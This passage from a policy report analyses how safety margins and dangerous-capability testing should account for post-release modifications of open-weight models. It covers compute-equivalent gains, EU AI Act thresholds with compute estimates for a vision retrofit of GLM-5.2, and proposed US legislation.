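where S is the highest score among the tested versions, T is the danger threshold and m is the margin. Testing only the released version with no margin is the special case in which S comes from one version and m is zero.

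Suppose that T is 60 on a test of laboratory assistance, and that a text-only model scores 45 but would score 62 with vision. A developer that tests only the text version would release it, even after adding a 10-point margin to its score, because 55 is still below 60. A developer that also tests a version with vision would find that it exceeds T. A 20-point margin would have stopped the release too, but it would also stop a model that vision raises only from 45 to 50. A margin large enough to catch the retrofits that matter most therefore also leads developers to withhold harmless models.

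Davidson and colleagues offer a way to think about the size of m. They measure an enhancement by its compute-equivalent gain,

CEG = C′ / C

where C is the compute used to train the enhanced model, and C′ is the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. In one example, a mathematics score rose by 20 points with 200 times as much training compute. A better way of training the program that picks among the model's answers added 8 points, which gives a CEG of about 200^(8/20) ≈ 8. The same relation can be turned round to set a margin. To cover an enhancement with a CEG of 5, the margin on that test would have to be

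m = 20 · ln 5 / ln 200 ≈ 6 points

and a CEG of 20 would require about 11 points.

The survey's estimates are of limited help in choosing a margin, because they range from about 5 to over 3,900. Recent results also vary widely. Further training in hacking barely helped gpt-oss-120b but more than doubled the score of Z.AI's model on ExploitBench. The two results come from different tests and different amounts of training, but a developer choosing a margin in advance would not have known which result to expect.

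The method also fails for an ability that the model lacks. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a CEG is meaningless when no model could do the task without the enhancement. No amount of extra training on text would let a text-only model look at a photograph, so adding an image encoder has no compute equivalent. A margin suits gradual gains, such as those from better prompts or somewhat better fine-tuning data. For new types of input, the developer has to build the retrofit or a good stand-in.

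The margin can take forms other than a number of points. In 2023 Anthropic counted a task as passed if its model succeeded at least 10% of the time, and considered a warning threshold met if the model passed half the tasks. Google DeepMind uses the term "safety buffer" in its framework and considers whether a model has met or will meet a critical capability level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework only 25% for describing how it allows for enhancements after training. The paper recommends that the company explain which enhancements it used and how it forecast later gains. It also notes that reasoning models can be enhanced much further, since users can often improve the results by paying for more computation.

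If progress makes the buffer too small, Google DeepMind may test more often or lower the score that triggers an alert. That is sensible for a model on the company's own servers, but the buffer for an open-weight model has to be large enough on the day of release.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate their models and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models. Publishing the weights under an open-source licence exempts smaller models from some paperwork, but it does not exempt models with systemic risk. The duties also apply to companies outside the EU that put a model on its market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3%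 of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies can follow a code of practice to show that they comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code is voluntary. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 of the code, which requires companies that sign to use state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning a serious effort to bring out the model's best performance. That effort must match both what likely misusers could do and the setting in which people are expected to use the model. Examples of elicitation include more computation per answer, better harnesses, tools and fine-tuning.

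The natural reading of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is that signatories should test cheap, well-known retrofits, because the likely misusers of an open-weight model include people who can download a projector. But the Code's examples don't mention new types of input, and a company could argue that attaching an image encoder creates a new system and doesn't elicit anything from the old one. The Code also asks for a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the assessment, so a company that refused to test a vision retrofit would still have to explain why its margin was large enough to cover one.

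Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), an outsider who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. It recognises that few modifications currently do, and its *General FAQ* calls such cases exceptional. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

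The one-third test doesn't apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), anything the developer later builds on the same large training run remains part of the same model. The developer's existing duties would therefore cover an official vision version, however little compute it took.

The Commission shifts the duties to outsiders above one third because it considers that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. The Commission doesn't state in its guidelines that smaller modifications are foreseeable. But if the outsider has no duty to assess a small modification, only the original developer could be responsible for doing so.

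### What share of GLM-5.2's compute did the projector use?

Baseten's retrofit shows how far below the test a useful modification can fall. The following estimate uses the Commission's own approximation, six operations per parameter per token, with the 40 billion parameters that GLM-5.2 uses for each token. It rests on three assumptions:

- Z.AI trained GLM-5.2 on 30 trillion tokens. The true figure isn't known, but this is about what Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5.
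- Every image took up the maximum of 4,096 tokens, and its question and answer another 104.
- Baseten's two passes through 66,000 images cost as much per token as ordinary training. Because the backbone was frozen, the real cost was probably about a third lower.

The original training then comes to

6 × 40 billion × 30 trillion = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations

and the supervised training of the projector to

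6 × 40 billion × (2 × 66,000 × 4,200) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations

which is 0.0018% of the original. The number of active parameters cancels out, so the share is simply 554 million tokens divided by 30 trillion. It doesn't matter that the projector has only 49.5 million parameters, because every training step also runs the whole language model.

The same division gives the share for the other retrofits in the GLM-5.2 test plan that involve training.

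| Modification of GLM-5.2 | Training tokens | Share of original compute |
|---|---|---|
| Baseten's projector, supervised training | 0.55 billion | 0.0018% |
| Brief training for a longer context | 1.7 billion | 0.006% |
| Computer use | 20 billion | 0.07% |
| Vision, with all weights trained | 380 billion | 1.3% |
| The Commission's threshold | 10 trillion | 33.3% |

Baseten would have needed about 18,000 times as much supervised training to reach the threshold. If Z.AI used only 15 trillion tokens, Baseten would still have needed about 9,000 times as much. At $3 per H100-hour, the price assumed in the test plan, training on 10 trillion tokens would cost nearly $7 million.

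The estimate leaves out the image encoder, which adds less than a tenth, and Baseten's reinforcement learning. Baseten hasn't published the number of steps. If each of the 512 examples in a batch involved about 6,100 tokens, counting both generating the answer and training on it, a batch would take about 10¹⁸ operations. Even 1,000 batches would raise the total share to only 0.016%.

Training compute is therefore a poor guide to whether a retrofit matters. Training the projector took a tiny fraction of the compute threshold but gave GLM-5.2 a new type of input. The Commission could still decide that such a change is significant, since the one-third figure is only an indicator, but its statements about small modifications suggest it won't.

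At an estimated 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, the original GLM-5.2 would fall just short of the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Reinforcement learning and the generation of private training data also count towards the total and could push it over the threshold. If the total stayed below the threshold and the Commission did not designate the model, Z.AI would have no duty under the Act to test any version of GLM-5.2 for systemic risks.

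If outsiders can't find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines lower the threshold for a model without systemic risk to a third of 10²³ operations. Training all of GLM-5.2's weights for vision would exceed that, at about 9 × 10²² operations, while training the projector would use about 250 times less compute than the threshold. Whether the same modification brings duties could therefore depend on how much the original developer had disclosed.

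### The United States

American guidance on this point is voluntary. The second draft of NIST's guidance on misuse risk, from January 2025, recommends that developers anticipate and measure misuse risk before they deploy a model. The White House has recently become more demanding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and describes approval before release as the administration's current approach in practice.

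Three proposals in Congress, none of them law as of 4 December 2026, would go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
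| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* has the clearest link to modifications. Its July 2026 text counts a developer's own later fine-tuning towards a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. By the estimate above, GLM-5.2 used about a fourteenth of that. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) says the regulator would have 180 days to define a "substantial" modification of a model. A definition based on compute would miss projectors, as the European test does, but one based on new abilities could include them. Trahan has since revised the bill, so these details may have changed.

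The MONITOR Act would give the government the most direct opportunity to ask about retrofits, because a developer would need its approval while the weights were still private. The SAFE AI Act would best equip evaluators to build modified versions themselves, by giving them access to the developer's staff and software. Its sponsors outlined it in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) and then published a discussion draft. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. For open weights, the effect of that liability would depend largely on whether it continues after someone else modifies the model.

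The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Until then, it would still be mainly up to developers whether likely modifications are tested before a model's release.
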